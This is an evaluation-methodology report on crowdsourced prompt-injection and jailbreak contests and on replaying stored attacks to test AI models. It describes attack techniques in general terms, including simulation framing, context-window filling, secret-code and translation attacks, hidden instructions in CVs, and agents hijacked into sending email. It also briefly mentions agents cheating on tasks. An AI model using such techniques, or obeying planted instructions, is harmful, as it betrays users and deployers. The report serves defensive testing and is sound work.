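Several organisers chose goals that a program could check. HackAPrompt's program checked whether the model had produced the required phrase, and LLMail-Inject's checked whether the assistant had sent the required text to the required address. This leaves little room to dispute whether an attack worked. But the phrases and emails were harmless in themselves, so the successful attacks prove only that someone could override the model's instructions.

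Gray Swan's agent contest covered less clear-cut violations, such as giving out prohibited information. Automated judges made the first ruling, and contestants could appeal to experts at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the late-2025 contest, a program usually checked for the harmful action, while a language model scored how well the agent had concealed it. An attack passed if it scored above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The organisers based that threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so an assessor who cares about concealment should read a sample of borderline cases.

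### What the organisers withhold

The published part of a corpus can be much weaker than the whole. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks from its late-2025 contest, all aimed at an open-weight Qwen model, and none of them worked on any of the closed models (those whose weights are not public). The organisers selected these attacks because they fail on closed models, so a company that tests its own closed model against them would learn very little from a perfect score.

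The developers in that contest received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The UK and US government AI institutes received everything. Outsiders, including auditors, can ask Gray Swan to run an evaluation on the full benchmark and get a result without seeing the attacks. The benchmark from the earlier agent contest is also private. For another benchmark, b³, only the part that its creators call lower quality is public, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues.

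Organisers have good reasons to withhold attacks. Publishing attacks that still work would help criminals, and Gray Swan also wants to keep its benchmark items out of training data.

LLMail-Inject is much more open. Microsoft published every submission and every defence except its commercial classifier. It did publish that classifier's verdict on each submission, so outsiders can recalculate the results. Tensor Trust released everything except a small number of entries that broke the game's terms of service, such as those containing adult content.

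Microsoft's licensing is also clear. The dataset has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Under the entry rules, contestants had to submit their own original work and gave Microsoft permission to include it in a public dataset. A provider can therefore trace its right to use an attack back to the person who wrote it. If a corpus has less clear terms, the provider should keep copies of the licence and the entry rules from the day it obtained the data.

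An open licence for results doesn't necessarily cover the attacks. Gray Swan publishes its charts and their data under a Creative Commons licence, but the licence doesn't give access to the private test items.

### How prizes shape the attacks

HackAPrompt shows how strongly prizes can influence which models a crowd attacks. Its organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. But they gave double points for breaking ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry against FlanT5-XXL. In the practice area, contestants sent 276,506 prompts to ChatGPT, 227,801 to FlanT5-XXL and only 55,854 to GPT-3. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the bonus and the prize.

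They also deducted points for long prompts, which encouraged contestants to trim their attacks as the deadline approached. The size of the penalty is unclear. The published formula subtracts a prompt's length from 100,000, but the worked example subtracts it from 10,000. Length is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so a 500-token prompt would lose 0.5% of the points under the formula and 5% under the example.

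Huntr, a bug bounty site, has run a contest that likewise rewarded the shortest prompt and banned all automated tools. A corpus from such a contest would probably contain few long attacks and no machine-generated ones, even though criminals have no reason to avoid either.

Paying for volume encourages contestants to find one template that works and apply it everywhere. A prize for the first break encourages them to try targets that nobody has broken, but gives them less reason to return once someone has succeeded. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest had a $171,800 prize pool and rewarded the number of breaks, speed and first breaks. Its corpus contains groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five different behaviours. Because the contest used all three incentives at once, there is no way to tell how much of this repetition was due to paying for volume.

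Organisers can also push participants to write new attacks. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them. The original text classifier detected 60% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, but only 43% of those from the second phase. Another detector, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model has drifted from its task, detected 76% in the first phase and 90% in the second. The new attacks were therefore different, but not harder for every defence to detect. Microsoft also changed several defences between the phases, so the blocklist may not explain all of the change in detection rates.

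Tensor Trust had a similar problem when leading players kept reusing attacks on weaker accounts. Its creators began to restrict attacks on lower-ranked players, for example by banning vowels. This forced players to be inventive, but it also produced some attacks that real criminals would have no reason to write.

At DEF CON in 2023, contestants competing for a graphics card had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Anyone who tried every task had an average of less than two and a half minutes for each, so the time limit probably skewed the collection towards attacks that work quickly.

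The organisers of a later DEF CON contest offered a grand prize for the best single submission and looked for major flaws instead of one-off jailbreaks (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*). That approach is suited to getting a few well-argued reports, but it is a poor way to collect thousands of attacks for replay.

### A few authors, many copies and mostly English

A few people can produce most of a corpus that has hundreds of contributors. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If those 50 people all overlooked a method, the other 414 may not have tried it often enough to find out whether it worked.

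The organisers also found five templates that succeeded in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Four of them each came from a single person. One of those four, which presents the conversation as a simulation, appears in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A provider could truthfully report that its model resisted all 63 attacks, even though it had tested only one idea from one person.

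An assessor should ask what share of the attacks the ten most active people wrote. This is easy to work out for LLMail-Inject and Tensor Trust because each entry has a team or player number. But HackAPrompt's practice prompts, which make up 93% of its collection, are anonymous.

Even attacks by different people may not be independent. Tensor Trust shows players the attacks made on their accounts, partly to help them improve their defences, and Toyer and colleagues found that players reused ideas from these in their own attacks. One trick, which relies on a rare token that the model couldn't repeat, went viral a few weeks into the game. Such copying weakens the evidence that a large number of attacks can provide.

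Standard deduplication catches only some copied attacks. For the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan compared digital fingerprints of the texts, which removes exact copies but misses a copy with one extra comma. It also removed copies only within each combination of model and behaviour, so the same text could remain in the data once for every model it was tried on. All 63 simulation attacks remained in the data after this process.

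Exact copies can make up a large part of a raw collection. Tensor Trust's 126,808 attacks contain 69,906 distinct texts, and LLMail-Inject's unique prompts are 45% of its submissions. Microsoft's team sorted LLMail-Inject's unique prompts into 500 groups by wording. The 20 largest groups had between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each, or 10% to 29% of the unique prompts in total. The team considers this diverse because no single group dominates. That is reasonable, but a provider that samples at random will still draw many similarly worded prompts from the same few groups.

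Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may just be the same attack repeated. He reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks made them easier to hijack.

Language coverage is often poor, even when contestants come from all over the world. HackAPrompt attracted people from more than 50 countries, but that is little indication of which languages they wrote in. Some of Tensor Trust's restrictions limited players to standard English words. In the late-2025 contest, only 1,550 of the 271,588 chats (about 0.6%) used non-English text or switched languages as a strategy. A corpus like this is very weak evidence that a model is as safe in Latvian or Maltese as in English, which matters to a regulator responsible for the whole EU.

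### Which of the EU's four risks the collections cover

These collections are strongest on prompt injection and policy violations. In Gray Swan's agent contest, participants repeatedly broke every model on every type of behaviour they tried. Indirect prompt injection succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for direct attacks. Attacks like these are a useful starting point for the maker of the applicant-ranking tool, who worries about instructions hidden in CVs.

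But the code of practice requires providers to assess four specific risks, and the collections cover those much less well:

| Risk named in the code | What the contests cover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gray Swan privately tests jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | Expert checks on whether the answers would work |
| Loss of control | Very little | Tests of what a model does when it could evade oversight |
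| Cyber offence | Malicious code in Gray Swan's agent contest; cybersecurity at DEF CON | Long, realistic attacks on computer networks |
| Harmful manipulation | Scams in Gray Swan's agent contest; misinformation at DEF CON | Evidence of effects on people's beliefs or behaviour |

Prompt injection and cyber offence are different risks, though they are easy to confuse. When an attacker hijacks an email assistant, the AI is the target. The code's cyber risk is mainly that a model could help someone attack other people's computers. A model that resists every injection in LLMail-Inject could still write effective malware for anyone who asked.

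Crowdsourced attack corpora contain little on biological misuse, partly because organisers avoid it. A public archive of jailbreaks that produced working weapon instructions would itself be dangerous. Schulhoff and colleagues chose a harmless target phrase so that their contest wouldn't generate dangerous content. Microsoft barred illegal content from its contest and chose a neutral goal.

Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. It uses attacks from its public contests to test models itself. According to its tracker, for example, jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 2.9% of single attempts, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are relevant to the code, but they measure how often the safeguards fail, not how much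 the answers would help someone build a weapon.

Because of secrecy, the attacks that matter most for weapons risk are the ones auditors are least likely to find in a public corpus. A provider that relies on public collections to test for this risk should say so and explain how it covered the missing attacks.

Loss of control is thinly covered for a different reason. Jailbreaks reveal little about what a model does when nobody is attacking it. One of the tracker's tests for this risk instead measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios.

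### What crowds do better than small teams

The best evidence in favour of crowds is the variety of their attacks. Researchers often build benchmarks by combining a few templates with many scenarios. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite WASP, whose 84 attacks are based on two templates. Fewer than 5% of attacks from earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but 32% of those from the crowdsourced LLMail-Inject did. Many of its attacks read like ordinary work emails, which is probably why simple text classifiers missed so many of them.

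Crowds also find attacks that the organisers didn't expect. HackAPrompt's organisers thought their ten challenges were robust, but contestants solved nine of them within a few days. Contestants also found a method new to the organisers, which fills most of the model's context window so that the model has room to print the target phrase but nothing after it.

This talent turns up in unexpected places, so a company would struggle to hire for it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Michigan Public (2023) describes a community college student who went to DEF CON specifically for the AI challenge, where contestants used words instead of code.

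But this advantage may be shrinking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He still thinks a student without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly. Professionals already do well in these contests. LLMail-Inject's prize winners included staff of the security companies Trend Micro and SK Shieldus.

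These contests show that crowds beat a researcher's list of templates, but they didn't compare crowds with five skilled testers who had a month to work on the same model.

The evidence that crowds bring local knowledge is weaker still. Most of these contests set everyone the same tasks, so contestants had little opportunity to use what they knew about their own countries, such as insults, scams and political rumours that a team in California might miss. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance takes a more direct approach by recruiting universities and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). A provider that wants to know how its model handles election rumours in Romania should recruit Romanians to test it on Romanian elections.

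## Checking whether stored attacks stand in for real attackers

A provider that replays stored attacks uses them as a substitute for the people who will attack its product. An assessor can't judge how good the substitute is until the provider describes those people.

### Naming the attacker

The code of practice ties the strength of elicitation to the misuse actors in the provider's scenarios. But "malicious users" is too vague to compare with anything. A usable description covers skill, time, number of attempts, access and tools. The applicant-ranking tool, for example, could face two very different attackers:

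| | Applicant acting alone | Company selling doctored CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | No security training | Experienced at prompt injection |
| Time | One evening | Months |
| Attempts | One CV per vacancy | Thousands |
| Access | Learns only whether an interview follows | Buys the tool and sees every ranking |
| Tools | An ordinary chatbot | Automated attack software |

Access also includes how much of the model the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model itself, who see its probabilities for each possible output, and who see only its final answers. Neither attacker in the table sees more than the final answers. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

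The next step is to compare this attacker with the people who wrote the stored attacks. Contestants in LLMail-Inject knew how the defences worked, got feedback on every submission and lost nothing by failing, but they couldn't see the assistant's system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that successful teams in the first phase made an average of 89 submissions before they first beat a text classifier, and 506 before they first beat a language model acting as a judge. Only the company, not the lone applicant, would get that many tries.

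The applicant could, however, copy an attack from the internet that took somebody else 500 tries to find. Replaying stored attacks imitates such an applicant well but imitates the company poorly, because the company would keep revising its CVs until one reached the top.

The number of attempts matters even if the attack never changes, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI, the NIST centre that works on AI testing, reports that the average success rate of five hijacking attacks on an AI agent rose from 57% to 80% when each was tried 25 times. A replay that runs each attack once would miss this increase.

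### Why replay tends to understate risk

Most stored attacks come from attempts to break other models. After its late-2025 contest, Gray Swan reran its 2,679 selected attacks on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus, but the 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest.

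*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. Successful attacks on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many attacks on weaker models failed against the strongest one.

Gray Swan's set consists mostly of attacks on less robust models, so the attacks would probably have a low success rate against a strong new model even if it had serious weaknesses of its own. An assessor should ask for separate results for the attacks that broke the most robust models, even though there may be only a few dozen such attacks.

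A failed replay doesn't prove that the developer fixed anything, either. Some of Gray Swan's attacks failed when the company reran them on the same model they had originally broken. Gray Swan ran each attack only once per model, so *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* recommends repeated runs.

The biggest weakness of replaying stored attacks is that the attacks don't adapt to the defence. If a filter blocks one suspicious phrase, only a live attacker can reword the phrase to get past it.

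CAISI measured the difference on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in one workplace, and tested them on other tasks there. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

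### When replay misleads in other ways

Replay can also overstate risk. Stored collections usually contain only attacks that have already worked, so their success rates are higher than those of live attempts. In Gray Swan's contest, 8.5% of live attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 45% of the replayed attacks. Neither figure measures how often real criminals would succeed.

A replay can also test for a failure that the product can't have. Most LLMail-Inject attacks try to make an assistant send an email, but the applicant-ranking tool has no email function. A tester could add one, but any email it sent would show a failure only in the test version. It would be better to rewrite the attacks around the tool's real task. Abdelnabi and colleagues did something similar when they used a language model to give successful attacks new goals. Against GPT-4o, 28% of the rewritten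 attacks uploaded a file and 45% deleted a calendar entry, compared with 58% success on the original email task.

Attacks designed to get past safeguards that the product lacks cause the opposite error. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed contest attacks on two models and found that those disguised to fool detectors worked only about 0.4% of the time. A product without a detector could look safe because the disguises confused the model, even if the same attacks would have worked in plain wording.

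The test environment also affects how often attacks succeed. In *CounterSteer*, removing the scenario's built-in protective instructions raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. A provider should therefore replay attacks with its product's own instructions instead of the contest's.

### What changed when attackers adapted

The most thorough comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The defences fell into four groups:

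- **Added instructions:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO
- **Training on known attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor
- **Hidden checks that attackers aren't supposed to know about:** Data Sentinel and MELON

The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence and revised the attacks based on the results. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For example, MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

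For defences against prompt injection in agents, the team used 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It compared one standard attack template with an automated search that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
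| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the most useful for an assessor. The fixed template never worked against this model, even with no added defence. A provider could have added any of these defences and credited it with a perfect score, although the model would have scored the same without the defence.

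The study also included a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and together beat all 40 challenges. Both people and the automated search attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the crowd, because many people tried each scenario independently while the search got a single run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

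A defence that someone eventually beats can still slow attackers down. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. That reduction would matter a lot to an applicant who can send only one CV, but much less to a company that can try thousands. But for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was. Their results therefore don't show how well an amateur would do. Some defences, suited only to certain tasks, fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

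The main limitation for judging a crowdsourced corpus is that the fixed test in the table used a single template. A varied corpus would probably have narrowed the gap with adaptive attacks. For example, LLMail-Inject attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 32% of the time, well above the results for templates but far below the 96% for adaptive attacks. These figures are only a rough guide because the tasks differed.

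### What later studies add

Several studies support the main finding. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often overestimate how well defences work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. That figure comes from 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, so it isn't a general failure rate.

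Fixed tests are also becoming too easy. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the leading models had largely mastered the standard prompt injection benchmarks by autumn 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise describes models as increasingly robust to known static attacks and recommends contests for finding new ones.

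Automated attackers can use what they learn from attacking one model against others. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned to break one leading model and then succeeded against others it had never faced, including GPT-6-Luna. The attacker also broke a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks.

Other results show that replaying a good corpus can still be a demanding test. LLMail-Inject attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5, neither of which was in the contest. On other agent benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports similar evidence from Gray Swan's earlier agent contest. A single stored attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and the attacks also worked well on the two models that hadn't been in the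 contest.

Newer models can do much better against the same attacks. Gray Swan's late-2025 set succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. The comparison is partly unfair because some of the attacks had been selected for breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there were at most 369 of these (nine for each of 41 behaviours). Even if all of them worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks must have succeeded on the older model, compared with at most 19% on the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore better at resisting attacks developed against other models. The replay doesn't measure how it would do against people trying to break it directly.

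Adaptive tests can mislead too. *RAISED* (2026) introduces a defence against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with a published adaptive tool. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool earned no reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Providers should be equally careful when an automated attacker fails.

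It is also unclear how well adaptive attackers would do against defences that restrict an agent's actions regardless of what the model has read, for instance by blocking every email to an unknown address. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing this with an attacker who knows the rules the defence enforces.

### How publication spoils a test

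Once organisers publish a corpus, they can't control who trains on it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts in the public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, and noted that nobody can track how many people have downloaded them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests using JailbreakBench's stored attacks as a starting set for training models to resist jailbreaks. *SoK* (2025) combined 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into one public dataset, so a developer could easily train on one of those sources without knowing it.

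Training on known attacks may make users safer, but those attacks are then a poor test of the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) says developers may increasingly make their systems refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. A tester can check for this by putting a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe, into the wording of a known jailbreak. If the model refuses, it is probably reacting to the wording rather than the request.

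One remedy is to withhold some attacks. The public version of the b³ benchmark omits the 210 strongest attacks, partly to make it harder for developers to train for the test. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports that these averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the public attacks. A good result on the public attacks is therefore much easier to achieve.

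To detect contamination, organisers should split a corpus at random instead of by strength, and publish only one half. If a model does much better on the published half than on the hidden half, it has probably trained on the published attacks. Near-copies in opposite halves can spoil the comparison, so it helps to keep all of a team's attacks in the same half.

An assessor should also ask who can see the hidden part. For example, the attacks Gray Swan gave to developers are no longer a hidden test for those developers. A provider should list the attacks it received before the test and report its results on them separately.

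Canary strings can help reveal whether a model has trained on a corpus. The organisers put a unique random string in every copy of the files. Testers later compare the probability the model assigns to this string with its probabilities for other random strings of the same length (tianpan.co, 2026, a personal blog). An unusually high probability suggests that the files were in the training data. But the check fails if developers filter the string out or if someone copies the attacks without it. Testers also need access to the model's probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

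The most reliable protection is a supply of new attacks. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark quarterly. A model can't have trained on an attack written after its training ended, although the developer may have updated its filters since then. A test report should therefore state when the attacks were written, when they were shared with the provider, and when the provider last changed the model and its defences.

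### What replay does well

Testers can easily replay stored attacks after every update. The b³ benchmark takes 3,150 runs per model, including five repeats of each test, and needs no new human attackers. Bazinska and colleagues used it to compare 34 models under the same conditions, and found that the ranking remained stable when they changed how they selected the attacks.

Replaying stored attacks is also good for catching old defects that return. Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking tool fixes a flaw that let hidden white text change the rankings, then accidentally removes the fix while adding support for a new file format. Replaying the original attack would reveal the mistake within minutes. A live team might look for new flaws instead of retesting the old one.

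When a provider compares two versions of its product, a rise in the success rate of stored attacks is more informative than a fall. If the attacks worked 2% of the time before an update and 9% afterwards, under the same settings and with enough repeats to rule out chance, the product has probably become less safe. If the rate falls from 9% to 2%, the product may be safer, or the developer may have trained on those attacks.

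### Replay first, then attack live

Replay and live testing work best together. Before starting, the provider should describe the attacker and fix the version of the product, the forbidden goals and the rule for judging success. It should then:

1. **Replay the stored attacks.** Run each one several times against the complete product, and separate those that the developer had already seen from those it hadn't.
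2. **Run a live adaptive round.** Give people, automated tools or both the same goals, with the time, access and number of attempts that the described attacker would have. Tell them how the defences work, unless there is a good reason to think that real attackers wouldn't know. Reserve some tasks for the final measurement, as *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) does with 21 of its 31 scenarios.
3. **Report both results and the gap.** Use the share of goals that attackers achieved, because one replayed prompt and one live attempt aren't comparable units. If replay achieves 2 of 40 goals and the live round achieves 14, the provider should report 5%, 35% and a gap of 30 percentage points.

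The stored attacks can also help with the live round. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned partly from techniques used in the company's contests. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that Shade was trained against Claude models, so its results for different developers' models aren't strictly comparable. Providers that use such a tool should check that it works well against their own products.

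A large gap means the stored attacks were a poor substitute for the attacker the provider described, so the release decision should rest mainly on the live result. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the product may be strong or the live attackers may be weak. The provider can test the attackers by asking them to break an older version with known flaws. If they can't, the provider needs better attackers before it can rely on the small gap.

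## Calculating what an attack success rate shows

Suppose a provider replays 10,000 stored attacks against its new model, once each, and its judge records no successes. A rival reports an attack success rate of 4% for its own model. These two numbers don't establish that the first model is safer, though it may well be. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, to a degree that depends on how similar the attacks are, how many tries a real attacker would get, and how often the judge misses a success.

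### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of another quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal. They borrow from measurement theory, which social scientists use to check whether a number captures the concept it stands for. They consider two rates comparable if the quantities they estimate can sensibly be compared and each test measures its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, would fail the first condition.

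In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method broke a Llama 2 model on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. But their method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

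Repeating requests can have this effect without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers increased, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested on the same model had a success rate of 88%, though with a different judge.

An attack success rate depends on the goals tested as much as on the number of tries. Chu and colleagues compiled those 160 requests as examples of forbidden ones, but the set includes a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Even well-chosen goals differ in difficulty. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, models that were not under attack gave unsafe responses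 to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. A provider could improve its average just by testing more requests about violent crime.

Scoring rules can also greatly change the result. Researchers often count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule under which every attempt must succeed. If an attack works half the time and is tried five times on each request, its success rate is 97% under the lenient rule and 3% under the strict one.

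Two follow-ups from 2026 show how large these effects can be. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when a program checked the responses for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing they were. In one set of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Under the original settings, the first succeeded 64% of the time and the second 32%, but under the new settings the rates were 16% and 66%.

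*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests one attack under 36 settings. The attack teaches the model a secret code and then makes the request in that code. The best setting succeeded against Mistral-7B on 81% of requests, and the average setting on 16%. Across all the settings, 100% of requests succeeded under at least one. All three rates are correct, but the 100% is the one that matters to an attacker who can try every setting.

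A comparison of two models' attack success rates can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which attacks succeed against both models half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

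The provider with the clean record therefore can't claim to be safer than its rival until it knows which goals, attempts, scoring rule and judge produced the 4%. The simplest solution is to run the same test on both models and check the judge on a sample of answers from each.

### What zero successes can rule out

A clean run doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If one attack in 10,000 works, a run of 10,000 independent attacks will still come out clean about 37% of the time. Statisticians therefore look for the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a run this long would come out clean only 5% of the time. For large samples, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

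3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

This would be a strong result if each attack were a separate test, but crowdsourced collections contain many near-copies. Suppose the 10,000 attacks fall into 50 families, each with 200 variants of the same idea. If the model has learned to resist an idea, most of its variants will fail, so the 200th adds very little evidence to the first.

The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by Kish on surveys that sample many people from the same neighbourhoods. It depends on the correlation within families. A correlation of 0 means that one variant's result gives no information about the others, and 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. With an assumed correlation of 0.2:

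Design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.2 = 40.8

Effective sample = 10,000 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 245

95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ 245 ≈ 1.2%

The limit is now 40 times as high, although the provider ran the same test. The code of practice lists a large enough sample as one way to show internal validity, so an auditor should look at the 245 as well as the 10,000.

Adding more variants to each family would barely increase the effective sample. If the provider doubled every family to 400 variants, it would have 20,000 attacks but an effective sample of about 248. Adding 50 new families instead would double the effective sample to about 490.

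Kaur warns that putting an effective sample into the formula for independent trials is only a rough method. A better one is the beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own success rate. For this case it gives a limit of about 0.4%. The table shows both methods for several assumed correlations:

| Correlation within families | Effective sample | 95% limit, rough method | 95% limit, beta-binomial |
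|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 913 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 245 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The provider can't estimate the correlation from its clean run, because correlation here describes how successes bunch together and the run had none. The estimate has to come from earlier runs in which some attacks worked, preferably runs of the same families against an older version of the model. An assessor who doesn't trust the provider's estimate can use the bottom row, which doesn't require one. No family produced a success, so if the families are independent, at most 5.8% of such families would produce one.

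Published measurements suggest that 0.2 is not too pessimistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.258 between repeated answers to the same prompt, which reduced its effective sample from 2,400 answers to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 between questions built from the same rule, and an effective sample of about 130. Neither study involved attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which did, attributes 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded to which forbidden behaviour the attacker sought. That figure is on a different statistical scale, so it can't go straight into the formula above, but it shows that results can depend heavily on the attacker's goal.

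If earlier runs are detailed enough, a provider can model the difficulty of each family and goal instead of relying on one average correlation. NIST found that statistical models of this kind quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, but it did not test them on red-teaming.

Showing that one version is safer than another takes more data than estimating an upper limit for one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running the same attacks on both versions makes the comparison more precise, because an attack family that is difficult for one version to resist is also difficult for the other.

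### Giving attackers more than one try

The provider ran each attack once, but a criminal can run it again. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same calculation applies to the provider's limits. At a rate of 0.03% per try, the most favourable limit in the table, an attacker would still have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. At 1.2%, the chance would be 70% over 100 tries.

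These calculations assume that every goal is equally hard. Suppose the average success rate for single tries is 1% because one goal in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Attackers would achieve 1% of the goals, however many times they tried. A model that would eventually fail on most goals could have the same average, so the average isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

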